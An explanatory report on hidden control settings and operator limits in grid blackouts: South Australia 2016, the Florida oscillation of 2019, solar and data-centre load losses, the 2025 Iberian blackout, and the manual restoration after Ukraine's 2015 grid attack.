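On 28 September 2016, six weeks after the Blue Cut Fire, a hidden setting contributed to a blackout of all of South Australia. Before the blackout that afternoon, the state was using 1,826 megawatts, of which wind farms supplied 883, gas plants 330, and two links from neighbouring Victoria 613. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the power system of southern and eastern Australia. According to its report *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), AEMO's real-time tools showed the system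 in a secure state.

When the voltage at a wind turbine falls below roughly 80 to 90 per cent of normal, its controller switches to a ride-through mode until the dip is over. Each dip strains the drive train and tower and heats the resistors that absorb surplus energy. Many turbines therefore count how often they have used this mode, and disconnect, stop producing or reduce their output if the count passes a limit within a set period. Five of the wind farms running that afternoon had a limit of two dips in two minutes, three had a limit of five, and several others could tolerate ten.

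Two tornadoes then damaged three transmission lines within a minute.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16:16:46 | A fault on a local line in Adelaide causes a shallow voltage dip |
| 16:17:33 | The first storm-damaged line fails and causes a deeper dip |
| 16:17:59 | A second line fails briefly and reconnects |
| 16:18:08 | The second line fails again. Turbines at the five wind farms with the lowest limit exceed it and begin to disconnect |
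| 16:18:13–16:18:14 | A third line fails. Automatic reclosing reconnects it to the fault, which causes another dip |
| 16:18:15.1 | Three more wind farms exceed their limit. A ninth, which stops its current in every deep dip and recovers slowly, also falls to zero |
| 16:18:15.8 | The main link to Victoria disconnects |
| 16:18:16 | South Australia loses all supply |

The nine wind farms lost 456 megawatts in under seven seconds. Power from Victoria rose at once to replace it, until automatic protection detected that the two networks were falling out of step and disconnected the main link. That removed about 900 megawatts more. South Australia's automatic load shedding was set to start at 49 hertz but needed 150 to 250 milliseconds to act, and the frequency fell from 49 to below 47 hertz too fast for it to respond in time.

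Control-room operators could see the storm, the failed lines and the falling output, but not the counters in the turbines. After the first group passed its limit, they had only about seven seconds to act. The same wind farms had surprised them at about 15:40, when turbines shut down in very high wind and imports from Victoria rose some 160 megawatts above the secure limit. That loss was visible, and the grid could tolerate it while AEMO's dispatch system brought in other generation, which brought imports back under the limit within 15 minutes.

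AEMO did not know about the dip limit because the wind farms had supplied simulation models that left it out. Physical tests had not revealed it either. Testing ride-through properly means short-circuiting a live network, so grid operators mostly check compliance by watching how a plant responds to real faults over the years. That method can't reveal a limit that no past sequence of faults has reached. Some turbines had perhaps come close to the limit that same morning, when one 275 kV line had two faults, both at 10:35. If both dips were deep enough to count, the turbines with the lowest limit had no allowance left for the next two minutes.

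AGL, which owned some of the wind farms, said in its statement on the report that they had performed in line with their design, performance standards and licences, and that all its active turbines had ridden through at least three faults. AEMO's data fit this account, because most of the turbines with the lowest limit disconnected only after riding through the third dip. AEMO acknowledged that the performance standards had no specific requirement that would have prevented the loss, but concluded from its simulations that the link to Victoria would have held if the wind farms had kept producing.

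The Australian Energy Regulator's *Black System Event Compliance Report* found that AEMO had not taken all reasonable steps to keep itself informed of abnormal conditions before the event, though it found no breach of AEMO's core duties. AEMO had assessed the weather risk at 8:30 and did not review its decision when forecasters later raised their estimate of the strongest gusts from 120 to 140 kilometres an hour. It argued that a review would not have changed the decision. More caution about the lines might have led AEMO to reduce imports from Victoria, which would have left more spare import capacity to cover a sudden loss of generation. But AEMO could not have predicted from a weather forecast that eight wind farms would suddenly lose output at almost the same moment.

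Once AEMO knew about the limit, it could manage the risk without waiting for new equipment. From 3 October it treated the simultaneous loss of several wind farms as a realistic event and restricted their output until the owners changed the settings. The owners of the eight farms raised their limits to at least six dips in two minutes, and some to 20 in two hours, so the original values had not been physical limits. On 3 March 2017 three severe faults occurred on the South Australian grid within two seconds. Every running wind farm that had previously had a limit of two stayed connected, and AEMO thought the old settings would probably have disconnected at least some of their turbines.

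### Florida, 2019: eighteen minutes of swinging power

Early on 11 January 2019, power began to swing back and forth across the Eastern Interconnection, the shared grid that covers most of the eastern United States and Canada. NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) traces the swings to one steam turbine in Florida. Unlike the losses in California and South Australia, this disturbance lasted long enough for people to notice it, telephone each other and try to stop it.

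If a power plant suddenly loses the load on its generator, the steam still flowing into the turbine can spin it dangerously fast. To prevent this, a control function on the Florida turbine compared the steam going in with the electrical power coming out, and shut a set of valves to cut off the steam if they differed by more than 20 per cent. Its calculation of the electrical power depended on a single voltage-measuring transformer. That night a bad connection in the transformer's cabinet failed, and the calculated output fell well below the real output.

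The controller closed the valves in response. The turbine's real output dropped, both values being compared approached zero, and the apparent mismatch disappeared. After a preset delay, the controller reopened the valves and the power surged back. The measurement was still wrong, so the mismatch returned and the controller closed the valves again. Each cycle took about four seconds and moved the plant's output by about 200 megawatts.

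A large grid has natural frequencies at which groups of generators swing against each other. The Eastern Interconnection has one at about a quarter of a cycle per second, which matched the rhythm of the valves, and it is also easy to excite from Florida. Power flows swung by about 50 megawatts as far away as New England. Voltage swings at one substation grew from about 4 to 8 kilovolts during the event, although the plant's own swings stayed constant, and NERC could not explain why. The natural swings die away quickly once nothing is driving them, which limited the danger.

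The plant's protection against a bad measurement failed because the three devices that calculated its power output all took their voltage from the same transformer. The control system required two of them to agree, but all three were wrong together. The standby computer at FirstEnergy had failed in a similar way in 2003, when it took over the stalled alarm program. The plant's protective relays used other transformers, so they measured a normal voltage and did not disconnect the turbine.

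### Finding the source

The operators at the Florida plant received alarms for a lost voltage signal and for abnormal thrust on the turbine, and they soon saw the valves opening and closing. An alarm identifying the control function responsible was active in the plant's computer system, but the operators could not see it. While they worked through possible causes, the grid's balancing authority, which matches generation and demand in an area, called several times to ask whether anything was wrong. After 18 minutes, the operators had neither found the cause nor regained control, and the superintendent decided to shut the turbine down.

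The reliability coordinators noticed the swings fairly quickly. Some saw them through phasor measurement units, sensors that record voltage and current many times a second against a common clock, while others saw them in SCADA data or heard from worried power plant staff. But they didn't know where the disturbance came from. Their shared hotline was unavailable because of complications from an earlier call, so they telephoned each other one at a time, and some of the information they passed on was wrong. An early account, *EI Oscillation Event* (Fritch, 2019), lists a hotline notification among the coordinators' actions, but NERC's final report corrects this. Nothing the coordinators did helped to stop the oscillation, and they confirmed its source only several hours after it had stopped.

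Voltage angles, which show how generators in different regions lead or lag each other, gave clues to the location. They swung by about nine degrees in Miami, three and a half near Atlanta and two in New York State. These readings came from a research network with sensors across the whole grid, and the coordinators had no common tool that could combine such data and point to a source. Even a strong swing is not conclusive evidence. One generator far from Florida kept oscillating for about ten seconds after the faulty turbine went offline, apparently because its own voltage regulator was badly tuned. An engineer who looked only at that generator's data could have suspected the wrong plant.

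Acting on the wrong suspicion could have made things worse. Some power plants came off automatic generation control during the event, which did not reduce the swings. As the event began to subside, several balancing authorities were considering disconnecting larger generators for safety, which would have removed healthy capacity from a disturbed grid and left the faulty turbine running. *Power System Oscillations*, a technical text, treats finding the source as a necessary step before correcting or disconnecting it.

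NERC recommended that turbine controls not depend on a single measurement or act repeatedly at a frequency close to the grid's natural oscillation frequency, and that designers consider having the turbine shut down automatically if such an alarm persists. It also recommended that coordinators have tools to detect oscillations, procedures for contacting each other and training in what not to do. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2021) adds that the plant and the balancing authority should talk as soon as either notices large swings in output. *IEEE Electrification* (2021), an engineering magazine, still described better data sharing, grid-wide tools and joint procedures as needed improvements.

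### What a better display could have changed

In Florida, a better display might have shortened the disturbance considerably. The alarm that would have explained the valves existed, and the coordinators' data showed the swings, but the people involved had different parts of the evidence and poor means of combining them. They also had no clear rule for how long to investigate before shutting the turbine down. In California and South Australia, neither a better display of the same data nor more attentive or better trained operators would have helped, because the decisive settings had never reached the control room in any form.

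Control-room operators can prepare for a hidden setting once it is known, as AEMO did from October 2016, but someone has to discover it before a fault triggers it. Operators can sometimes prepare without knowing the cause. After the first loss on the day of the Blue Cut Fire, it was reasonable to expect another, although nobody yet knew why the inverters had stopped. Three solar plants stayed 400 megawatts below their earlier output until the next day, reportedly because the balancing authority had ordered it, and NERC thought this may have reduced the losses from the faults later that afternoon. South Australia had no such warning because the first large loss blacked out the state.

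The two kinds of surprise overlap somewhat. The plant's operators watched the valves move but could not see which control function was moving them. There had been warning signs since August 2018, when the plant began recording odd spikes in output every few weeks, but these were easy to dismiss as a brief loss of signal. A design review could have found that the three measuring devices shared one input, but such reviews are a job for the plant's engineers, not for operators on a night shift.

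Better models can help expose hidden settings, but only if the modellers include the behaviour those settings produce. AEMO's models had no dip counter. When NERC's task force simulated faults in California after the fire, its software could not reproduce the false frequency reading, so the engineers assumed that the manufacturer had already fixed that problem. The manufacturers had found it by playing recordings of the real fault into actual inverters and observing their response. Such tests are slower than simulation, but they include features that nobody thought to document.

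### Solar losses after the warnings

NERC's Blue Cut report recommended an industry-wide alert about inverter settings, and ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* confirms that NERC issued one. Another loss followed on 9 October 2017, four months after the report, when another fire in Southern California led to the disturbance analysed in NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018). NERC's *April and May 2018 Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbances Report* describes two more in Southern California.

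The problem also appeared in other states. NERC (2021) reported that a fault near Odessa, Texas, on 9 May 2021 reduced solar output by more than 1,100 megawatts, at plants up to 200 miles away. It was the first widespread loss of this kind on the Texas grid. In April 2023 solar plants in south-western Utah dropped output after a fault, and the American Public Power Association summarised the cause as the protection and controls inside each plant. NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* notes that NERC had by then described the pattern in numerous earlier reports.

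*Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, by WECC, the body that oversees reliability in the western grid, describes four more losses between March and June 2024. The largest involved 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind power, and another included batteries. Relays had correctly cleared the original fault in all four cases.

The individual repairs may have worked despite these repeated losses. The changes in South Australia did work in the next disturbance that tested them. Solar capacity has also grown quickly, so a loss of 1,000 megawatts in 2024 may represent a smaller share of the plants exposed to a fault than it did in 2016. NERC investigates mainly the large events, and nobody publishes a count of the faults that solar plants ride through without trouble. Even so, alerts and repairs at particular plants did not stop large losses from recurring elsewhere.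 Each new installation has its own settings, so a grid operator that knows about one unwelcome feature may still not know about the others.

### Data centres that leave the grid

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line in the Eastern Interconnection and caused a permanent fault, according to Power Magazine. The grid then unexpectedly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. Data centres' own equipment, rather than the line or its relays, had moved them off the grid supply when the voltage dipped. PJM, which coordinates the region's grid, places the event in the service area of the utility Dominion, most of which is in Virginia.

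The data centres' control logic resembles the wind turbines' dip counter. In *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, Bauer (2025) of NERC described a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy, in which a facility tolerates the first two dips and leaves the grid at the third. Automatic reclosing can use up those strikes when the fault is permanent, because each attempt to reconnect the line causes another dip. *Data Center Load Loss* (Bauer, 2025) therefore advises grid operators to consider this loss of load when they configure reclosing.

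A sudden loss of demand raises both frequency and voltage. Grid operators had long planned for the loss of a large generator, but Modern Power Systems reports that they had not anticipated a loss of load on this scale. They could not have stopped the data centres from disconnecting, but they had time afterwards to respond to the high voltage, for instance by switching off capacitors that normally support voltage.

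NERC's *Incident Review* of the event warned operators and planners that large data centres and cryptocurrency mines could stop drawing power from the grid during faults that relays clear normally. Bauer asked for simulation models of such facilities and for studies of how much load a single fault could remove. He acknowledged that NERC still needed to learn how each facility would respond to a voltage dip. As of March 2025, it had not been settled whether large customers should have to register with NERC, as the owners of large power plants do. Without registration, NERC's standards give it little control over a data centre's settings.

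NERC returned to the subject in January 2026 with an *Incident Review* (2026) of how cryptocurrency mines reduce their demand during voltage dips and then restore it. PJM recorded another loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand in the Dominion area on 17 February 2025, and its largest so far on 22 July 2026. After the July loss, its operators brought supply and demand back into balance within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC allows, and used voltage equipment to lower the high voltage. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the data centres: "They should not disconnect from the grid." PJM's control room now knows that they might, but the customers control the settings that determine when they disconnect.

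## The 2025 Iberian blackout: control modes and manual voltage control

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power because the voltage rose, unlike in Virginia, where data centres left the grid because the voltage dipped. More than 50 million people had no electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain. Power plants disconnected one after another to protect themselves from high voltage, in the first European blackout of this kind. As in South Australia in 2016, the control room did not know some of the plants' settings. But the control modes that affected events that day were mostly set by public rules or chosen by control-room operators that morning.

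European law requires an expert panel to investigate a blackout of this size. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set one up two weeks after the blackout. Its *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the panel's work. The panel's 49 members came from grid operators and regulators, including Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish transmission grid, and the Spanish regulator CNMC. Experts from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect, led the panel. It published an account of the facts in October 2025 and its final report, with causes and recommendations, on 20 March 2026.

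### Surplus reactive power

A lightly loaded line produces more reactive power than it absorbs. If nothing else on the network absorbs the surplus, the voltage rises until equipment disconnects to avoid damage.

Generators and some power-electronic devices can absorb reactive power and vary the amount from moment to moment. A cheaper option is the shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power whenever it is connected. Engineers call it static because it is either on or off and cannot adjust as the voltage rises and falls.

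### The modes in force

Spain's wind and solar farms ran at a fixed power factor, which means they absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to the power they produced. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) notes that a 2014 royal decree governed this practice and that the amount absorbed did not depend on the voltage. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, calls the practice almost unique among grids with so much wind and solar power. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) is a detailed source on the control room, but it predates the panel's final report, and two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for it and supplied much of its data.

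A solar farm producing 100 megawatts at a power factor of 0.98, the strongest setting EPRI reports, absorbs about 20 megavars of reactive power. If a negative electricity price leads the owner to halve the output, absorption falls to about 10 megavars, even if the voltage is already too high. A plant in voltage-control mode would measure the rising voltage and absorb more.

Only conventional plants (nuclear, coal, gas and large hydroelectric) had to regulate voltage, and the rules were lenient. A plant complied if it met its target in 75 per cent of the five-minute samples in each hour, so it could miss the target for 15 minutes in every hour. The whole collapse took less than two minutes. Few such plants were running. EPRG (2026), an energy research group at Cambridge, counts ten that provided dynamic voltage support, with few in the south. One of the two that Red Eléctrica had scheduled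 for the south-west had become unavailable the night before, and EPRI found that nobody had scheduled a replacement.

Control-room operators connected and disconnected the shunt reactors by hand. They also took lines out of service to keep the voltage down, because a disconnected line produces no reactive power. In France, by comparison, the grid operator RTE has put about half of its static equipment under automatic control.

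The direct-current link between Spain and France also had different control modes. In AC emulation, its controller varies the flow as the phase angle between the two grids changes, much as the flow on an ordinary alternating-current line would vary. In constant-power mode, it holds the flow at a chosen value. After oscillations in December 2016, the Spanish and French grid operators agreed to switch the link to constant-power mode whenever their grids oscillate against each other, presumably because in AC emulation the flow would oscillate too.

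### From the oscillations to the collapse

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) describes the panel's timeline in detail. The panel's slides, published as ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), give the times of the main disconnections to the second. The 10:30 entry comes from EPRI.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 10:30 | Voltages begin to vary widely, at one point by about 45 kV in five minutes. Some large customers disconnect |
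| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate 0.63 times a second, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower oscillation, 0.2 times a second, runs across the whole continental grid |
| 12:32:00 | The oscillations have died away and the 400 kV network is below 420 kV. Voltages start to rise |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts. Small wind and solar plants lose another 208, and net demand on local networks grows by about 317 |
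| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects on high voltage, with 355 megawatts of generation behind it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, a loss of 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, a loss of 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
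| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link disconnects and the system collapses |

In the first minute, power plants lowered their output, partly in response to the market, so they absorbed less reactive power. There was no short circuit or damaged line. If the large plants that reduced output by 500 megawatts all ran at a power factor of 0.98, the grid lost about 100 megavars of absorption. Spanish rules required a conventional plant to be able to absorb reactive power equal to at least 15 per cent of its rated power, so replacing the loss would have taken all the absorption guaranteed from a plant rated at almost 700 megawatts.

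Each plant that disconnected then stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the plants that remained. The loss of solar output on local networks also changed the flows on the main grid, where some lines became less loaded and so produced a larger surplus of reactive power. Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries, but it responds to low frequency. Disconnecting customers does not lower a high voltage, and EPRI thinks it may have raised the voltage further.

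The direct-current link kept sending power to France at its fixed setting after the other connections were lost. In AC emulation, the flow might have fallen as Spain's phase angle fell behind France's. That could hardly have saved the grid, which collapsed only five seconds after losing synchronism. The panel's simplified diagram of root causes does not include the link's mode.

The exact order of events remains uncertain because many clocks did not agree closely enough to establish it, according to passages of the panel's final report reproduced in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). Some plant owners had no fault recordings, so the panel could not find out why those plants had disconnected.

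### Why the countermeasures raised the voltage

Operators had dealt with both oscillations before the voltage rose out of control. Following a protocol that Red Eléctrica shared with RTE, they reduced Spain's exports, reconnected lines within the country and changed the mode of the direct-current link. Large flows over long distances make it easier for groups of generators to swing against each other, and extra lines tie the groups together more firmly.

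But lower exports left the lines more lightly loaded, so they used up less reactive power. The reconnected lines added reactive power of their own, and some had been out of service for that reason. To reduce exports, Red Eléctrica also had to lower production. Most conventional plants were already near their minimum output, and the control room needed them for voltage control, so wind and solar plants reduced their output instead. Because these plants ran at a fixed power factor, they absorbed less reactive power as their output fell.

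Disconnected reactors made this worse. While the grid was oscillating, the voltage fell too low at times, and operators disconnected reactors to raise it. When the oscillations stopped, the voltage was no longer too low, but many of the reactors were still off. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.

The panel judged that the measures damped the oscillations and left voltages within the operating range. EPRI concludes that the plan was relatively ineffective. It estimates that the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly swings die away, was 1 per cent or less during the oscillations, whereas good practice is above 5 per cent. A ratio measured during an oscillation is limited evidence of how well the operators' response worked, and both episodes ended within a few minutes. But operators had reconnected lines after an earlier oscillation at about 11:05, and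 that did not prevent the next ones.

EPRI also doubts that one protocol suits every oscillation. Natural swings between regions require lower power flows and stronger ties, but a forced oscillation, like the one from the Florida turbine in 2019, continues until somebody finds the source and stops it. The panel traced the 0.63 hertz oscillation to unstable converters in one area of southern Spain, so the control room may have been treating an equipment fault as a grid weakness.

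### How much time a person had

The panel's slides attribute the unused reactors partly to the "processing time" of manual switching, but give no figure for it. EPRI's review of the morning allows a rough estimate. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and changed the voltage setting of the direct-current link twice. These 24 actions averaged one every 25 seconds. The operators worked fast, but they already knew what they wanted to do and may have been sharing the work. Noticing a new problem and deciding what to do about it would take additional time.

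| Period | Length | Switching actions possible at the morning's fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| End of the second oscillation to the start of the voltage rise | About 10 minutes | About 24 |
| Start of the rise to the loss of the Granada transformer | 57 seconds | 2, if operators began at once |
| Granada to Badajoz | 19 seconds | None |
| Badajoz to the loss of the direct-current link | 8 seconds | None |

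The last three periods add up to 84 seconds. If an operator had needed one minute to notice the rise and choose a reactor, and another 25 seconds to connect it, the reactor would have come on at 12:33:25, one second after the last link to France disconnected. The minute is an assumption, but even if it were halved, the operator would have connected only one reactor before the Granada transformer failed, with two seconds left.

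There was also little to notice at first. At 12:32:00 the voltage was below 420 kV, and Spain allowed its main network to run at up to 435 kV. An alarm set at the Spanish limit would have sounded well into the rise. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the alarm and the first disconnections could have come almost together. Voltage was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). Under European rules for classifying incidents, a voltage violation counts only after 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that caused the blackout was too short to qualify.

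The ten minutes before the rise look more promising. Operators did reconnect some reactors then, and the panel credits this with helping to keep the voltage stable until 12:32. They had reason not to connect them all. Two oscillations had just pulled the voltage down, and a third would have been more dangerous with every reactor already lowering it. Since each reactor is either on or off, leaving some disconnected to guard against low voltage made the grid less prepared for high voltage.

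Operators had better opportunities to act even earlier. On the evening of 22 April, the voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes, passed 440 kV in places and disconnected some users of the grid. On the day of the blackout, the voltage varied widely from 10:30. EPRI asks why nobody called on hydroelectric plants, many of which had shut down that morning because of the market. They start quickly and regulate voltage, and many have stabilisers that damp oscillations. Gas plants start too slowly to have helped much at noon. EPRI found no public explanation for leaving the hydroelectric plants off, though there may have been one.

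### Did anyone misunderstand a mode?

Mode confusion requires a false belief, and the control room operators seem to have been right on the main points. Red Eléctrica knew that renewable plants did not respond to voltage, so it calculated every day how many conventional plants it needed. Its operators chose the link's constant-power mode themselves. EPRI reviewed recorded calls, supplied by Endesa, in which operators discussed the shortage of plants able to control voltage in the south. EPRG described the rise in voltage as "NOT unexpected".

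Red Eléctrica says it planned the day assuming that every plant would meet its obligations, but several conventional plants did not. pv magazine reports the panel's finding that operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. A display could have shown a gas plant in voltage-control mode while the plant was absorbing half the reactive power operators expected. This comes close to mode confusion, because the mode did not do what people believed it did. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel found such mismatches had occurred in Spain before, which made the belief a poor basis for planning.

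Some disconnections were unexpected. Many plants had protection settings that did not follow the rules or did not suit the grid, and some disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a spike pass. Small rooftop systems, which no grid operator could see or control, also disconnected. These surprises resemble those from hidden inverter settings in California and Australia.

Rules and known limitations explain the rest of the blackout more than confusion does. Regulations kept renewable plants from helping to control voltage and accepted weak performance from conventional plants, with no financial penalty for missing the target. They also allowed the grid to operate right up to the voltage at which protection began to act. Operators could know all of this and still have no good options left at 12:32.

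Operators who know the control modes can still lose track of the state of the grid. They made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, mostly on reactors and lines. Contingency analysis typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so a burst of 24 actions in ten minutes can leave operators looking at out-of-date results. EPRI notes that control rooms commonly wait between such actions to see the effect of each one, and that transformers and customers' equipment on local networks respond late. It could not establish which analysis tools Red Eléctrica's operators had that day or what those tools showed. The pace of switching could plausibly have made them lose situation awareness, but the public evidence does not prove that it did.

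### Who blames whom

The panel found no single cause and left the question of liability to national authorities. Its slides contain no finding that a control-room operator broke a rule or made an error. They describe the response to the oscillations as following the agreed protocol, and treat manual switching as a property of the Spanish system. This does not clear the operators, because the slides do not address whether they should have called on more plants before noon, which is a question of judgement and authority.

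Red Eléctrica (2026) went further in a statement headed "Red Eléctrica no falló" (Red Eléctrica did not fail), claiming that the panel's report showed no breach or conduct on its part that could have caused the blackout. Since June 2025 it had blamed conventional generators for absorbing too little reactive power, and other plants for disconnecting when they should not have. It argued that its reactors and capacitors had worked correctly, but that static equipment cannot replace generators that regulate voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025) added in October that the first plants disconnected on local networks it does not run, while its own network was within the 435 kV limit. That seems to be true, but the limit left almost no margin before generators could disconnect, so staying within it gave little protection.

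EPRI's review, commissioned by Iberdrola and Endesa, gives the fullest account of the generators' side. It offers no opinion on liability, but many of its observations concern Red Eléctrica's choices, including the lack of a replacement plant in the south-west and the heavy use of manual switching. It also questions whether the panel's early comparison of expected and actual reactive power allowed for how nuclear plants work. Their automatic regulators hold the voltage at the generator's terminals, and staff adjust them by hand to meet the target on the 400 kV side. A shortfall in reactive power at such a plant might therefore reflect the design of the rules rather than a failure to follow them.

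The Spanish government held more than one party responsible for the blackout. Giorgi (2025), in *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*, reports that the government's committee found too little voltage-control capacity, poor planning and premature disconnections. The planning findings put Red Eléctrica under scrutiny. Even so, the American consultancy Grid Strategies, in *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions*, finds that the government and Red Eléctrica agreed that the primary cause was conventional generators' failure to control voltage adequately. The government also rejected the claim that reliance on renewable energy had exposed the grid to a blackout.

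The panel's simulations support the government against one version of that claim, in which critics argued that a grid with more inertia from heavy spinning machines would have survived. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that Spain would have lost synchronism "even with significantly higher inertia values". Renewable plants did contribute to the voltage rise, but mainly through a control mode that the law prescribed and most other countries had abandoned years earlier.

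### The case for more automation

Bainbridge warned about people left with too little to do, but operators in Spain's control room had too much to do, switching equipment by hand to control a process that changed within seconds. The case for automating this task is strong. Unused reactors were available but nobody could have connected them in time, and the panel's simulations show that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. During a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, an automatic scheme switched 35 devices in quick succession, which EPRI credits with helping to prevent a collapse.

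Automatic reactors alone are less certain to have prevented the blackout. They would have needed a threshold well below 435 kV to act early enough, and a delay long enough to avoid responding to the oscillations, whose cycles lasted about 1.6 and 5 seconds. A 15-second delay would have met both conditions if the voltage had crossed the threshold early in the minute before the Granada trip. Reactors also switch in large steps, and a badly designed scheme can switch them in and out repeatedly. Automatic voltage control at the wind and solar farms would have addressed the problem more directly, because the farms would have absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose.

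The cascade consisted almost entirely of automatic actions. Protection disconnected the plants and load shedding disconnected the customers, as their settings required. Some of the automatic voltage equipment was too slow. Automatic tap changers on transformers typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first step, while some voltages on the 400 kV side were changing by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. EPRI thinks this delay is the most likely reason the first plants had excessive voltage while the main network was still within limits. Spain therefore had too little automation to prevent high voltage, although it had plenty to disconnect equipment once the voltage was high.

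Automatic reactors would also give operators a new mode to track. An operator who disconnects a reactor because the voltage is low during an oscillation needs to know whether a local controller will reconnect it a few seconds later. Operators who no longer switch reactors every day will be less practised when they have to do it manually.

### Recommendations and progress

The panel made 23 recommendations, 13 of them tied directly to the causes of the blackout, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). It wants generators to regulate voltage wherever possible and grid operators to control shunt reactors automatically. It recommends that Spain keep its main network between 380 and 420 kV, like the rest of Europe, which would restore a margin of at least 15 kV before generators may disconnect. It also recommends that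 grid operators check protection settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, to find bad settings before they cause problems.

The panel recommends giving control rooms a live view of the reactive power still available and alarms triggered by how fast the voltage is changing. Such an alarm could have sounded soon after 12:32:00, while the voltage was still unremarkable, but that would have been too late for manual switching. It could have sounded earlier, on 22 April and at 10:30, when there was time to bring in more plants. The panel also recommends regular joint drills for grid operators and power producers. EPRI goes further and suggests a common European standard for training and certifying control-room operators, like the one North America already has.

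The panel describes its recommendations as voluntary and has no mandate to follow up on them. PV Tech reported in March 2026 that the Spanish government had already taken several measures. In its public response to the panel's report, summarised by Enlit, Red Eléctrica said that many of the recommendations were in place or under way in Spain. These statements come from or concern the bodies that have to make the changes, and they do not show how much had changed in the control room by late 2026. The share of Spain's shunt reactors that now switch automatically would help to judge this. In France, about half of the static equipment switches automatically.

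## Running the grid by hand: Ukraine in 2015 and the evidence on loss of skill

On 23 December 2015, attackers disconnected substations at three Ukrainian distribution companies and disabled the companies' control systems. About 225,000 customers lost power. Unlike the Spanish control room in 2025, which had working systems but too little time, the Ukrainian operators had time to respond but had lost their systems. They resorted to manual fallback, which means running a network without its usual automation. Security specialists who studied the recovery praised it, but warned that more automated companies might not be able to do the same.

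### How the crews restored supply

The companies sent field staff to the substations, where they switched the equipment from automatic to manual control and closed the breakers by hand. SANS, an American institute that trains security specialists, reported in January 2016 that all customers had power again within three to six hours. The company serving the region around Kyiv began losing substations at about 15:35 and had reconnected its 80,000 affected customers by 18:56. It counted 30 disconnected substations, so its crews must have restored one every seven minutes on average, working at several sites at once.

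The companies ran the grid by hand for much longer than the outage lasted, because they could not trust their infected SCADA systems and the attack had ruined some of the equipment that carries commands to the substations. According to a US government report of 25 February 2016, cited in SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the three companies were still operating in a "constrained" mode nine weeks after the attack. That term does not specify how much of the work people were doing by hand, or when normal operation returned.

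A distribution network can run for a long time like this, because losing SCADA does not in itself cut anyone off. The SANS account reports, from first-hand experience, that many SCADA systems have failed without an outage. Power keeps flowing until something changes, such as a fault or a line that needs maintenance. Then a crew has to travel to a substation to do what an operator used to do from a desk.

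The Ukrainian crews also had an easier task than restoring power after a national blackout. The attack affected a small share of the country's customers, and the crews were reconnecting substations to a grid that was still running, so they did not have to restart power plants or balance generation against demand.

### Would a more automated company have taken longer?

SANS warned that utilities "more reliant on automation" might be unable to restore large parts of their networks by hand. This was a professional opinion, and SANS offered no comparison to support it. It could be right for two reasons, which need different remedies. Such a utility may employ too few people to staff its substations, or its staff may no longer know how to do the work.

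Ukraine is also a poor example of a grid with little automation. SANS and E-ISAC thought the three companies made attractive targets because so many of their breakers could be opened remotely. Their crews could evidently still work by hand despite this remote control. It would help to know whether they had kept their manual skills because the automation was recent or because maintenance regularly took them to the substations.

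Staff from FERC, NERC and NERC's regional bodies asked eight American companies what would happen if the whole grid went black and SCADA and the EMS failed at the same time (FERC, 2017). All eight said they could still carry out their restoration plans, but that the work would take longer and need more people.

After a total blackout, grid operators begin with black-start plants, which can start without outside power. They use these to energise small separate networks, called islands, which they later join together. Without SCADA, someone has to stand at each substation, take switching instructions by telephone or radio and read the meters back to the control room. Power plant staff control the frequency from their own equipment. Control-room operators track progress with coloured pens on paper diagrams or magnets on a wall map. Most of the companies had a spreadsheet for checking that each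 island had enough spare generation. Substation meters generally show amperes while control rooms work in megawatts, so operators need conversion tables.

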